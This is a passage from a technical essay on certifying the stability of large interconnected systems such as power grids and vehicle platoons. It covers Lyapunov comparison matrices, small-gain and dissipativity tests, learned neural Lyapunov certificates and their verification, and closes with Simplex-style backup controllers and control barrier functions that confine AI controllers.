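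The final test uses a matrix with one row per subsystem, however complicated the subsystems are. A grid of 1,000 subsystems with 50 state variables each has 50,000 variables, but its matrix is only 1,000 by 1,000. *A Hierarchical Approach to Stability Assessment of Large Scale Interconnected Networks* (2016) describes a similar method for large networks and reports that most of the computing goes into finding Lyapunov functions for the small subsystems.

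The small examples from the beginning show what the test can and can't detect. With vᵢ = |xᵢ|, the two plants that raise output together have the comparison matrix

−1  2
 2  −1

Its eigenvalues are 1 and −3, so the test fails, and the plants are in fact unstable. The system x₁′ = −x₁ + 3x₂, x₂′ = −x₂ passes, because both eigenvalues are −1. But the frequency and supply pair, x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂, fails even though it is stable, because its test matrix has an eigenvalue of 0. The pair is stable partly because its two couplings have opposite signs, and the second step records only their sizes.

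### Twenty subsystems pass, twenty-one fail

Take n subsystems that each return to equilibrium at rate 1 when left alone, and let each affect every other with a strength of at most 0.05:

xᵢ′ = −xᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ, where |aᵢⱼ| ≤ 0.05 and the sum runs over all j other than i

Each row of the comparison matrix has −1 on the diagonal and 0.05 in the other n − 1 places. Its largest eigenvalue is −1 + 0.05(n − 1), so the test requires

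0.05(n − 1) < 1

With 20 subsystems the left side is 0.95 and the test passes. With 21 it is exactly 1 and the test fails.

This limit is exact for the worst combination of signs. Suppose every coupling is +0.05 and all 21 subsystems start with the same deviation s. Each equation becomes s′ = −s + s = 0, so the deviation never dies away. With 22 subsystems it grows. Therefore, no test that uses only the decay rates and the sizes of the couplings can show that deviations die away in a system of 21 subsystems.

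Most combinations of signs are much more benign. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May considered large systems with couplings drawn at random. If σ is the standard deviation of the couplings and C the proportion of possible links that exist, a large system in which each part decays at rate 1 is almost certainly stable when

σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is clearly above 1. For independent couplings of size 0.05 and random sign, with every link present, the limit is near n = 400. Random pushes mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of n instead of n itself.

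The worst case is extremely rare under May's assumptions. In a network of 21 subsystems and 420 couplings, a deviation can persist only if the subsystems divide into two groups (one of which may be empty), with positive couplings within each group and negative couplings between them. About one sign pattern in 10¹²⁰ has this form.

A large system is therefore hard to certify. With 400 subsystems, the Lyapunov test would require couplings below about 0.0025, a twentieth of the 0.05 that May's criterion allows. Alternatively, each subsystem would have to return to equilibrium about 20 times as fast on its own. A grid operator who insisted on this proof might have to give up much of the benefit of connecting regions, such as shared reserves, or pay for much more damping. The test is easier to pass if the network is sparse, because the row sum counts only actual neighbours. With ten neighbours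 per subsystem and couplings of 0.05, the row sum is 0.5, and the system passes however large it becomes. Many physical networks are sparse, but a market is not, because its price connects every participant to every other.

May's figure would also be a risky design target for AI components, because it assumes the couplings are independent. If 60% of them are positive rather than 50%, the limit drops from about 400 to about 100. Companies that buy the same charging program, or train their own on the same data, are likely to push each other in the same direction. If they all do, the limit falls to the one given by the Lyapunov test.

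### Links that come and go

The control theorist Dragoslav Šiljak developed vector Lyapunov functions into a theory of networks with changing connections, in work that began to appear in the early 1970s. He called a system connectively stable if it remains stable however its links are cut, weakened or restored. The stability test on the comparison matrix is enough to prove this. Cutting a link sets its coupling to zero, which is still within the bound, so v′ ≤ Λv continues to hold with the same v and Λ. The 20-subsystem network has 380 one-way links and hence 2³⁸⁰ possible patterns of connection. The same test covers all of these patterns and any sequence of changes between them, however fast.

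The proof must also cover the pattern in which every link is cut, so each subsystem has to be stable alone. A solar farm that depends on its neighbours to hold its voltage cannot meet this condition. The theory also assumes that cutting a link does not move the equilibrium. In a real grid, losing a line reroutes power and usually does move it. *A Multiple-Comparison-Systems Method for Distributed Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (Kundu and Anghel, 2016) treats a temporary cut as a disturbance. The fault pushes the state away from equilibrium, and the proof has to show that the state returns once the link is working again.

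Engineers still use Šiljak's idea. *A Connectively Stable and Robust DAPI Control Scheme for Islanded Networks* (2025) applies it to microgrids running without the main grid. Their controllers share information with one another, and the method calculates how strong these connections can be while still letting each generator tolerate disconnections and reconnections.

### Small gains around every loop

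Small-gain theorems start from how much each component amplifies its input. George Zames proved an early version for two components in 1966. Suppose the first amplifies signals from the second by at most 3, and the second amplifies signals from the first by at most 0.2. A disturbance that goes around the loop once returns multiplied by at most 0.6, so it shrinks on every circuit. The small-gain condition requires the amplification around every loop of components to be below one.

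A network can be unstable even if every loop in it has a gain far below one, because the effects of many weak loops add up. In the 20-subsystem example, the gain from one subsystem to another is 0.05, so a loop through two of them has a gain of only 0.0025, and longer loops have even less. The same is true with 22 subsystems, which can be unstable. One remedy is to collect the gains in a matrix Γ and require its spectral radius, the largest long-run growth factor under repeated multiplication by Γ, to be below one. For n subsystems the spectral radius here is 0.05(n − 1), which gives the same limit as before. Another remedy is to give each link a gain that already accounts for the addition. Nineteen neighbours with gains of 0.05 have a combined effect of at most 0.95 times the largest signal among them, so each link is given a gain of 0.95, and every loop gain is then below one. *Graph-Theoretic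 Stability Conditions for Metzler Matrices and Monotone Systems* (2019) works out both types of gain for matrices with nonnegative off-diagonal entries, such as Λ, by treating each row as a small system with one variable.

Real gains are rarely constant. A charging program may ignore small price changes and overreact to large ones. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) allows each gain to depend on the signal's size. Let s be a list of possible deviations, one per component, and let Γ(s) be the deviations they could cause in neighbouring components. If Γ(s) were at least as large as s in every component, the deviations might sustain one another indefinitely. The theorem shows that if no nonzero s has this property, with some margin, the whole network is input-to-state stable.

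A Lyapunov function for the whole network can also be assembled from those of the parts, as Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth show in *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009). For the two components with gains 3 and 0.2, assuming that these gains apply to the Lyapunov functions themselves, one choice is

V = max(V₁, 4V₂)

When V₁ is the larger term, it is more than 3 times V₂. The first component is then further from equilibrium than its neighbour's influence can keep it, so V₁ falls. When 4V₂ is larger, V₂ is more than 0.2 times V₁ and falls for the same reason. The larger term therefore always decreases. The scaling factor 4 works because it lies between 3 and 1/0.2 = 5, and such a factor exists only if the product of the gains is below one. Finding suitable factors is harder for a large network with nonlinear gains. Dashkovskiy and colleagues show how to do it by hand for three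 subsystems, but recommend a numerical algorithm for more.

### Proofs based on stored energy

Gains ignore the direction of a signal, which is why these tests reject the stable pair of frequency and supply. Dissipativity, which Jan Willems formalised in 1972, keeps this information by tracking energy. A component with input u and output y is dissipative if it has a nonnegative storage function S that satisfies

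S′ ≤ s(u, y)

The function s is the supply rate, and the inequality means that the component cannot store energy faster than its surroundings supply it. If the supply rate is u times y, just as electrical power is voltage times current, the component is passive. If the supply rate is γ²u² − y², the inequality limits the gain to γ, so bounds on gain are a special case of dissipativity.

For the frequency pair, take S₁ = x₁²/2 and S₂ = x₂²/2. The first component has input x₂ and the second has input −x₁, so

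S₁′ = −x₁² + x₁x₂
S₂′ = −x₂² − x₁x₂

The connection only moves energy from one component to the other, so the total energy falls at the rate x₁² + x₂², and would do so even if both couplings were 100 times as strong. The same argument works for the network of n subsystems if aᵢⱼ = −aⱼᵢ for every pair, so such a network is stable for any n.

A longer loop of passive components also tolerates more gain than the small-gain theorem allows, although the advantage shrinks with length. Under the secant criterion, the product of the gains of n components in a ring with negative feedback must be below sec(π/n)ⁿ, which is 8 for three components, 4 for four and about 1.3 for twenty. In *Diagonal Stability for a Class of Interconnected Passive Systems*, Arcak proves that, for the class of matrices that describes such rings, suitable positive weights for summing the storage functions exist exactly when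 this criterion holds. The weighted sum is then a Lyapunov function for the loop.

This method requires an AI component to be passive, which is a demanding condition. Delay alone can destroy passivity, even when the size of the response is unchanged, because a late correction can push in the wrong direction. The method therefore suits fast local controllers better than distant ones.

### Disturbances that grow along a chain

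A line of cars can pass all the stability tests above and still behave badly. If each car responds only to the one in front, the connections between cars form no loops. The comparison matrix then has zeros on one side of its diagonal, so it passes for a line of any length if each car is stable by itself. The line also meets the small-gain condition, since a chain of input-to-state stable systems is also input-to-state stable. After the leader brakes briefly, every car eventually returns to its original speed.

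A disturbance may grow as it passes back along a chain of vehicles. The chain is string stable if the disturbance does not grow. If each vehicle amplifies speed changes by a factor of 1.1 and the leader slows by 1 metre per second, the twentieth vehicle behind it slows by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 metres per second. In traffic moving at 30 metres per second, the thirty-sixth vehicle would have to stop. With a factor of 0.95, the twentieth would slow by only 0.36 metres per second. Researchers have looked for this kind of amplification in road tests of commercial cruise control.

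Ordinary asymptotic stability permits this growth because it limits only the eventual behavior of a chain of fixed length. A system that vehicles can join at will needs a bound that does not get worse as the chain gets longer.

### Letting a computer find the functions

For decades, engineers had to derive the functions and coupling bounds by hand, for example with trigonometric inequalities for power grids. Computers can now do much of this for systems with polynomial equations. An optimisation program can search for a Lyapunov function V such that V and −V′ are both sums of squares of polynomials, and therefore never negative. Kundu and Anghel note that the search becomes intractable beyond about six to eight state variables. Almost all systems of systems have more than that, so they apply the search to the subsystems instead.

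Kundu and Anghel (2015), in *A Sum-of-Squares approach to the Stability and Control of Interconnected Systems*, tested such an algorithm on nine Van der Pol oscillators, a standard nonlinear example, with random parameters that made each one stable on its own. Each oscillator has two state variables, for a total of 18, and the researchers grouped the oscillators into seven subsystems. Starting from the current value of its Lyapunov function, each subsystem computes a lower value that the function is certain to reach as long as its neighbours' functions stay at or below their own values, then sends the result to those neighbours. The subsystems repeat this until the values stop falling. If all the values reach zero, the network is asymptotically stable from that starting state.

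From one starting state, the values reached zero after two rounds. From another, closer to the edge of the estimated regions of attraction, the algorithm found no lower value for three of the seven subsystems in the first round, even though the network returned to equilibrium in simulation. The algorithm requires every subsystem's function to fall continuously, and in the simulation one rose briefly before falling. Adding a simple linear controller to each of the three subsystems was enough to obtain a certificate.

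Tighter bounds can make a large difference. In their other 2015 paper, Kundu and Anghel had each subsystem compute its own row of the comparison matrix directly. For one starting state, the largest real part of the matrix's eigenvalues was −0.078, compared with −0.001 under the traditional procedure. The traditional procedure also could not show that trajectories would stay in the region where its bounds held. Even with good bounds, a single comparison matrix often does not exist for a nonlinear network, because a subsystem's guaranteed decay rate approaches zero near the edge of its estimated region of attraction and becomes too small to offset the influence of its neighbours. Kundu and Anghel's 2016 method therefore uses a sequence of matrices, each covering one stage of the return to equilibrium.

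More recently, Liu and colleagues verified regions of attraction for ten coupled oscillators with 20 state variables, using Lyapunov functions represented by neural networks. With ordinary sum-of-squares functions, they could verify the network only after scaling down the regions of the separate oscillators to 0.15 of their original level, and a more densely connected network required 0.09. These results show that the calculation can be divided among subsystems, but the systems were small and artificial, with known equations, so the results are weak evidence that it will succeed on a national grid.

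### Secret gains, new members and loose bounds

Independent owners may refuse to disclose how their controllers behave, but they would not have to reveal their code and might not have to reveal much else. In *A Framework for Distributed and Compositional Stability Analysis of Power Grids* (2020), representatives of the subsystems check a matrix condition using data about their Lyapunov functions and the connections between them. The system operator then uses their local guarantees to establish that the whole grid is stable. An operator could also set limits in advance, such as requiring every member to decay at rate 1 or faster and accept a total coupling of no more than 0.95. Each owner would then need to certify only its own row. An owner could still report a false bound, or an honest one based on too few tests. A grid operator can refuse to connect a company that fails an audit, but usually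 no one has that authority over fleets of software agents on the open Internet.

New members are a more serious difficulty because each one adds a row and a column to the matrix. An operator can prepare by treating future members as existing subsystems whose links are currently cut. In the example, the row sum with 12 members is 0.55, so the same proof allows eight more. But the guaranteed recovery rate falls as they join, from 0.45 with 12 members to 0.05 with 20. This preparation also doesn't cover couplings that nobody has listed. If two companies start trading in the same market, they may begin to affect each other, but the old matrix will still have a zero for that coupling.

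For neural networks, the calculated bound on the gain may be much higher than the true gain. A common way to bound a network's gain is to multiply the maximum amplifications of its layers. For example, a small network can compute |x| by adding max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). Its true gain is 1, but each of its two layers can amplify some signal by √2, so the bound is 2. Ten copies in a row still compute |x| with a gain of 1, but the bound rises to 1,024. The bound is too high because it allows for all the layers reaching their maximum amplification at the same time, which never happens in this network. In the example with couplings of 0.05, a bound that is ten times too high reduces the permitted number of subsystems from 20 to two.

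A designer can reduce this gap with a more precise calculation, or by restricting the network's architecture from the start, as Yuan and colleagues did for voltage control. Clipping the output is simpler, but it only caps large reactions and leaves the gain near the equilibrium unchanged. A language-model agent may have no useful gain there, because changing one word in its input can reverse the instructions it gives. An engineer who treats those instructions as a bounded disturbance can prove that the system stays near its equilibrium, but not that it settles there.

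## Learning and checking Lyapunov functions for neural controllers

A sum-of-squares search finds only polynomial Lyapunov functions and requires the system's equations to be polynomial, which they rarely are with a neural controller. Several research groups have therefore used a neural network as the Lyapunov function, since a network can approximate almost any continuous function on a bounded region. A successful sum-of-squares search produces a proof along with the function, but a trained network is only a candidate until a separate program has checked it at every state in the region. An engineer who trusts that program does not have to trust the training.

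### Training against counterexamples

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) described a procedure for learning and checking Lyapunov functions that became standard. *Distributed Learning of Neural Lyapunov Functions for Large-Scale Networked Dissipative Systems* (Jena, Huang and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to networks of microgrids. For a single system with known equations, the procedure has four steps.

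1. Draw a few thousand states at random from the region of interest.
2. Adjust the parameters of the network V to reduce a penalty for violating Lyapunov's conditions at those states.
3. Run a second program that searches the whole region for a counterexample, meaning a state where V is not positive or does not fall.
4. If the program finds one, add it to the sample and return to step 2. If the program proves that none exists, stop.

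A simple penalty is

V(0)² + average over the sample of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V′(x))]

Each penalty term is zero when its condition holds, but a network that outputs zero everywhere also has no penalty. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by requiring V to lie between two increasing functions of the distance from the equilibrium.

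If the controller is also a neural network, step 2 can adjust it together with V. Zhou and colleagues start from a controller that already performs well and penalize departures from it. They also add 20 slightly altered copies of each counterexample, so that the networks learn to correct the area around it as well. Their line of vehicles passed after two rounds of training, a drone formation after three and a group of microgrids after six.

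Early versions of this procedure relied on general-purpose solvers, which slow down rapidly as the number of state variables grows. In 2024 Lujie Yang of MIT and her colleagues searched for counterexamples during training with a numerical method that needs less computation, then used a specialised neural-network verifier for the full proof. Their method also covered controllers that receive only some of the state variables.

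A trajectory can leave the searched region while V is still falling, so passing the check does not make the whole region a region of attraction. For the earlier system x₁′ = −x₁ + 3x₂, x₂′ = −x₂, the function V = x₁² + 4x₂² passes the check on the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1. But from x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.9, x₁ grows at a rate of 1.7 and the state leaves the square at once. The certified region is the largest set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the square, which here is the ellipse V ≤ 1. A trajectory that starts in the ellipse cannot leave it, because V would have to rise.

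### Why samples are not enough

A candidate Lyapunov function can satisfy every condition at every sampled state and still violate one between samples. Suppose V′ is −0.01 at samples spaced 0.1 apart. Three neurons are enough to add a spike of height 1 and width 0.08 to V′ between two samples. V′ then reaches 0.99 at the top of the spike, but the training penalty does not change.

Larger samples help less when a system has many state variables. With 20 variables, a bad region that covers half the range of each one takes up 1/2²⁰ of the volume, or about one part in a million. A random sample of 10,000 states has a 99% chance of missing it. The system's own dynamics may still lead trajectories straight into that region, even though random samples rarely land there.

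Samples can support a proof if there is a known limit on how fast the checked quantity can change. If the quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within a distance r of a sample, then a value of −Lr or lower at every sample guarantees that the quantity is not positive at any state. But systems with many variables can require too many samples. At 20 values per variable, a grid needs 400 points for two variables, 64 million for six and about 10²⁶ for twenty.

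Most verifiers check boxes of states instead of individual points. In the earlier example, x′ = −x + x³ with V = x², the derivative is V′ = −2x² + 2x⁴. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the first term is at most −0.5 and the second is at most about 0.48, so V′ is at most about −0.02 at every state in that interval. Between 0.7 and 0.9, the same estimate gives an upper bound of about +0.33. This bound is too loose to show whether V′ is negative throughout the interval, because the two terms reach their largest values at opposite ends. The verifier therefore splits the interval at 0.8 and 0.85 and repeats the estimate, which gives a negative upper bound on all three pieces.

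The solver dReal, which both Jena and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use, works this way. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and deeper networks need more boxes because the estimates loosen with every layer. For a single oscillator with two state variables, Liu and colleagues needed about 60 seconds to verify a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. A network with three layers of ten neurons each took about 2,000 seconds, although it had fewer neurons in total.

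V′ is zero at the equilibrium, so no box that contains the equilibrium can pass a test for strict decrease. Jena and colleagues leave out states and inputs whose squared size is below 0.05 or 0.06, so their check does not show what happens very close to the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues cover the area near the equilibrium with a quadratic Lyapunov function derived from the linearised equations and bounds on the nonlinear terms. They then prove that trajectories from farther out enter the small region this function covers.

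### Certificates for whole networks

The computation required grows quickly with dimension, so researchers who study networks check the subsystems separately and then combine the results. In the microgrid study, each microgrid learns a storage function for a given supply rate. A coordinator then tests whether the supply rates are jointly compatible with the connections between microgrids. If they aren't, it proposes new ones and the microgrids train again. Three or four rounds were enough in every test.

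Liu and colleagues instead train a function for each oscillator to satisfy Zubov's equation. They then look for levels, one per oscillator, that form a box-shaped safe region for the whole network. Zhou and colleagues (2025) aim at string stability, and *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) adds communication delays. Only these two studies certify neural controllers. Jena and colleagues learn linear controllers, and the oscillators have no controller.

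| Study | Largest tests | State variables | Computing time | Result of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jena and colleagues | 5 microgrids on a standard 123-node test network | 10 | 1,383 to 1,679 s, with training | Treating the network as one system gave no result |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 oscillators | 20 | 18,304 to 46,611 s, checking only | Sum-of-squares functions certified smaller regions |
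| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | 50 vehicles, 20 drones, 50 inverters | About 100, 120 and 150 | 1,108, 1,210 and 1,051 s, with training | Checking every member took over 4 hours |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | 50 vehicles, 50 drones, 50 inverters, with delays | About 100, 300 and 150, not counting delayed values | About 380, 1,100 and 2,000 s, checking only | Checking every member took over 5 hours |

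The certified regions are less impressive in size. On the five-microgrid network, the regions from quadratic functions were barely visible beside those from learned functions. But on a network of three microgrids, a neural method that treated the whole network at once certified a larger region than the distributed one. Splitting the proof saves time but makes the result more conservative. Jena and colleagues show their regions as two-dimensional slices and give no volumes.

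Liu and colleagues had to lower the levels of the separate oscillators to between 0.27 and 0.33 of their original values, compared with 0.15 using sum-of-squares functions. On the more densely connected network, the neural method failed with two layers of 20 neurons, but it reached 0.23 with two layers of 30 and 0.21 with three layers of ten. If the area of each oscillator's region shrinks in proportion to its level, lowering all ten levels to 0.27 of their original values leaves about two millionths of the combined volume. That figure exaggerates the loss somewhat, since each oscillator can still start about half as far from equilibrium as before. But a disturbance to all ten at once, such as a storm might cause on a grid, could easily fall outside the region.

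Neither study by Zhou and colleagues reports the size of a certified region. Both check their inequalities within a bounded operating range, so their proofs cover only starting states and disturbances that cannot push a component out of that range.

Simulations do show a practical benefit from certifying string stability rather than ordinary input-to-state stability. Zhou and colleagues disturbed a line of vehicles with a slow oscillation in speed of 7 metres per second. With the original controller, trained by reinforcement learning, the oscillation grew by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. A controller certified for ordinary input-to-state stability still amplified it by a factor of up to 1.12, while the factor for the string-stable controller never exceeded 0.994. At 4 metres per second, the factors for all three controllers were between 0.993 and 1.001, so a test with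 only this smaller disturbance would have missed the problem.

### Checking one member for many

The 50-vehicle line took no longer to certify than a line of ten because the proof consists of local inequalities that identical vehicles can share. For component i, the 2025 study requires

Vᵢ(next state) ≤ sum of γᵢⱼVⱼ over i and its neighbours + ψ|dᵢ|

Here dᵢ is the disturbance to component i, and the gains γᵢⱼ of each component must add up to at most 1 − ε. Apart from the effect of disturbances, the largest of the functions then falls to at most 1 − ε times its previous value at each step. In the long run it stays within ψ/ε times the largest disturbance. This bound does not depend on the number of components. With ψ = 1 and ε = 0.05, for example, disturbances of up to 0.01 leave no Vᵢ above 0.2 in the long run. The training program rescales each component's gains to the permitted total,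 so the candidate always meets the condition on their sum.

If each vehicle responds only to the one ahead, its inequality involves only those two vehicles. When all vehicles have the same dynamics, controller and function V, one check of that inequality covers every adjacent pair in a line of any length. In a star-shaped network with identical outer members, the verifier has to check only the centre and one outer member.

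The 2025 study's theorem meant to justify this reuse is too narrow because it matches every member of the new network with a different member of the verified one, so the new network cannot be larger. The 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues corrects this by matching each neighbourhood separately, which lets many pairs of vehicles correspond to the same verified pair. The matches must agree on which function V belongs to each vehicle.

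In a mixed system, the verifier needs one check for each different neighbourhood. With three models of car, each following the car ahead, that means at most nine checks, one for each ordered pair of models. With 20 models it means up to 400, or up to 8,000 if each car responds to the two cars ahead. A fleet of identical chargers running the same frozen network could also need fewer checks than it has chargers. The four companies from the opening example would each need a separate check, because their equipment, software and neighbours all differ. Companies that keep their controllers secret could not establish that any two of them match.

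Zhou and colleagues have a partial answer for components that are similar but not identical. Suppose a deviation is multiplied at each step by a factor between 0.5 and 0.9 that depends on the car. With V = |x|, checking the cars with factors 0.5 and 0.9 also covers all those in between, because a convex function's value at a weighted average of two points is at most the same weighted average of its values at those points. The same argument works when the equations depend linearly on several parameters, such as masses or response rates, provided V is convex and the verifier checks every combination of the parameters' extreme values. It does not cover controllers with different designs, such as two companies might use.

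Adding a member takes little extra work only if the existing members do not react to it, as when a car joins the back of a line in which each car responds only to the one ahead. When Zhou and colleagues attached five vehicles to five verified ones, checking took 61 seconds, compared with 236 when starting again. The total time fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds because most of it was training. On a power grid, the neighbours of a new plant do react to it, so their inequalities gain a new term and need checking again. The new term may also push the sum of a neighbour's gains above its limit, in which case someone has to retrain or weaken that neighbour's controller.

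### Delayed signals

Delays complicate the proof because a component's next state depends on its neighbours' past states. In their 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues use an approach that goes back to the Soviet mathematician Boris Razumikhin, who required a Lyapunov function to fall only when it is near its recent peak. They require component i to satisfy the local inequality only if no recent value of its own function or a neighbour's exceeds p times the present value of Vᵢ, with p set to 1.01.

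Two shortcuts made the calculation feasible for delays of one and five steps. The first reuses checks among identical members. Without it, verifying ten vehicles took about 4,700 seconds instead of 380, and verification did not finish within five hours for any network of 50. The second checks only histories that the controlled system can reach from its permitted starting states. Without it, verification did not finish even for the smallest network.

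The restriction also weakens the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues constructed the reachable histories by simulating the system without disturbances, so their check may omit histories that occur in practice. This is hard to avoid because there are so many variables. With a delay of five steps, the history of one vehicle and its predecessor has 24 coordinates, and a grid with only three values for each would have about 280 billion points.

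The Razumikhin condition itself has a more serious gap, because it puts no limit on a component's next value when a neighbour's delayed value is large. In one example, two components have a delay of one step and V = |x|. Each halves its own deviation unless the other's delayed deviation is more than 1.01 times as large, in which case it jumps to three times that delayed value. The deviation halves whenever the condition applies, so the pair satisfies the published requirements. But if one component has been at 1 and the other at 0, the deviations reach successive peaks of 3, 9, 27 and so on. A continuous version of the rule also diverges.

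The theorem therefore needs an extra requirement. It would be enough to require that, disturbances aside, each function's next value never exceeds a fixed fraction, below one, of the largest recent value in its neighbourhood. This gap in the proof does not show that the controllers are unstable, and the simulated vehicles and inverters did settle.

### What no algorithm can do

Two theorems limit what any automatic search for Lyapunov functions can achieve. The first concerns saturated linear systems, which multiply the state by a matrix A at each step and then clip every coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. In 2001 Vincent Blondel, Olivier Bournez, Pascal Koiran and John Tsitsiklis proved that the global asymptotic stability of these systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine it correctly for every matrix A with rational entries. Such a system can simulate a simple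 computer by storing the computer's memory in its coordinates, so a general test for stability could also be used to decide whether programs halt, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

The result applies directly to neural networks, because two standard neurons can do the clipping:

clip(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) − 1

Undecidability means that every correct procedure must leave some matrices undecided. The training loop is one such procedure, and it may run forever without finding a certificate. We can still prove that a particular network is stable. For example, if the absolute values in every row of A add up to less than one, the largest coordinate in absolute value shrinks at every step and the system is stable.

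Checking a candidate Lyapunov function on a bounded region is easier than finding one. For the usual kinds of formula, dReal is certain to finish eventually, though the practical obstacle is how long it takes. It either proves that no counterexample exists or reports a state that violates the condition to within a chosen numerical tolerance.

A stable system may also lack the particular kind of certificate that a program looks for. In 2011 Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo published this example:

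x′ = −x + xy
y′ = −y

Every trajectory converges to the origin, but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for the whole plane. On the trajectory that starts at x = y = k, with k above 1, x grows until y falls to 1, where x peaks at e^(k−1), or about 8,100 for k = 10. A Lyapunov function would have to be lower at this peak than at the start for every k. But a polynomial's value at the start grows no faster than some power of k, while its value at the peak grows exponentially. The only exception is a polynomial that does not depend on x along the line y = 1, and the same argument rules it out on a nearby line.

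The system does have a Lyapunov function, V = ln(1 + x²) + y². The logarithm offsets the exponential growth, and

V′ = −[x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²] / (1 + x²)

is negative everywhere except at the origin. Polynomials also work if the engineer needs a proof only for a bounded region. Where |x| is at most 10, V = x² + 26y² falls everywhere except at the origin, so it certifies every starting state with V ≤ 100. The theorem therefore rules out one type of global proof for some systems. It leaves open local proofs with polynomials and global proofs with other functions, which is one reason to try neural networks.

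### When the plant differs from the model

A verifier checks a model's equations, which the real plant never follows exactly. The guarantee for the plant depends on how the model's error behaves near the equilibrium. Suppose the model predicts that a deviation shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step. If the plant differs from this prediction by at most 0.1 times the deviation, the deviation still shrinks to at most 0.9 of its value at each step, and the plant converges. If the difference can be as large as 0.1 however small the deviation is, the proof shows only that the plant ends up within 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 of the equilibrium.

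A robust certificate builds such errors into the check. V has to fall for every plant within a stated distance of the model, so the verifier treats the error as one more unknown quantity. For their 2025 study, Zhou and colleagues train a neural model of each component and compare it with the real component on a grid of states. They bound the error everywhere by

e = largest error on the grid + ½(L_plant + L_model)|Δ|

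where |Δ| is the diagonal of a grid cell, and L_plant and L_model limit how sharply the plant and the model can respond to a change in state. Multiplying e by the steepest slope of V gives a safety margin, which they subtract from the right-hand side of the local inequality. If the largest error on the grid is 0.01, the two limits add up to 4 and the diagonal is 0.014, then e is about 0.038. With a slope of 2 for V, the margin is about 0.077.

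Subtracting a fixed margin makes the condition impossible to satisfy at the equilibrium. When every component is at its equilibrium and there is no disturbance, the right-hand side is zero before the subtraction and negative afterwards, but V is never negative. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence under a condition that no certificate can satisfy over the whole operating range.

By treating the model error as a disturbance, the engineer can still prove a weaker result, that the functions eventually stay below the margin divided by ε. With a margin of 0.077 and ε = 0.05, that limit is about 1.5, which may be as large as the whole operating range. A model ten times as accurate, on a grid ten times as fine, would lower the limit to about 0.15. Proving convergence to the equilibrium itself would require an error bound that shrinks to zero there, as in the first case above.

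Data alone cannot provide the error bound, because the limit L_plant has to come from elsewhere. An unknown plant, like an unverified network, could have a spike between grid points. Zhou and colleagues assume that the limit is known from physics, which is reasonable for a car or a turbine, whose mass prevents sudden changes of speed, but less so for a competitor's trading software. The measurements may also be impractical. The local model of a vehicle involves its own spacing and speed, those of the vehicle ahead, and a disturbance. With 20 values for each, the grid has 3.2 million points, including some just short of a collision.

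The method can fail completely if the model leaves out a variable. Suppose a brake takes half a second to respond and the model omits this delay. Two cars with the same spacing and speed may then behave differently because one driver has already pressed the pedal. The engineer has to add the pedal's recent history to the state, or treat its effect as a disturbance and bound it.

The verified networks are also tiny compared with much of the AI that companies deploy. Zhou and colleagues used three-layer networks with 64 units in each hidden layer, or fewer than 10,000 parameters for each function or controller. Networks of this size are adequate for regulating voltage or following another car. A language model has billions of parameters, and its input is text, which has no obvious operating range to divide into boxes. A proof for a system that contains a language model therefore has to rely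 on limits on what the model's output can do.

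## The case for confining the AI so that classical proofs still apply

An engineer can limit what an AI component does without understanding how it works, by placing a small verified program between the component and the plant (the physical system under control). On this view, the stability proof has to cover the plant, the verified program and the actions it lets through, but not the AI itself.

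### A trusted controller in reserve

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which let engineers upgrade the control software of a running system without trusting the new version. A complex controller with no guarantees normally runs the plant, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A decision module monitors the plant's state and switches to the backup before the plant reaches a state from which the backup can't recover it. Designers can use a Lyapunov function for the backup to find out which states are recoverable.

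In the two-variable grid from the beginning, for example, relays disconnect generators at a frequency deviation of 1. Suppose the backup is the original controller, under which the distance from the equilibrium always shrinks, so that it keeps the frequency within its limit from any state at a distance below 1. Suppose also that an AI program can change the supply surplus x₂ at any rate between −2 and 2, and that the module checks the state every 0.1 units of time. While the distance is below 1, it can grow at a rate of at most about 2.21, so it grows by less than 0.23 between checks. If the module switches to the backup whenever it measures a distance of 0.75 or more, the distance never reaches 1. The only fact about the AI that this calculation uses is the range of its output.

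Aerospace engineers use the term run-time assurance for the wider family of monitors that can override an untrusted controller. A similar principle works with human pilots. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, regardless of why the pilot has not pulled up, and returns control once the danger has passed.

Simplex's switch is all or nothing, so even a slightly excessive action from the AI can hand full control to a cruder controller. A safety filter can make a small correction instead. It is a verified program that changes or rejects a proposed action before it reaches the physical system.

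### Control barrier functions, step by step

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Suppose that the plant follows x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. By the chain rule, the rate of change of h is ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u. For h to be a control barrier function, every safe state must have at least one permitted action u that satisfies

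∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive number chosen by the designer. (The general definition replaces αh with an increasing function of h.) If h fell as fast as this inequality allows, it would shrink as e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A state that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there as long as the inequality holds. Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier function may rise, fall or stay constant, provided that it falls more and more slowly near the edge, so it leaves the AI more freedom but does not prove convergence.

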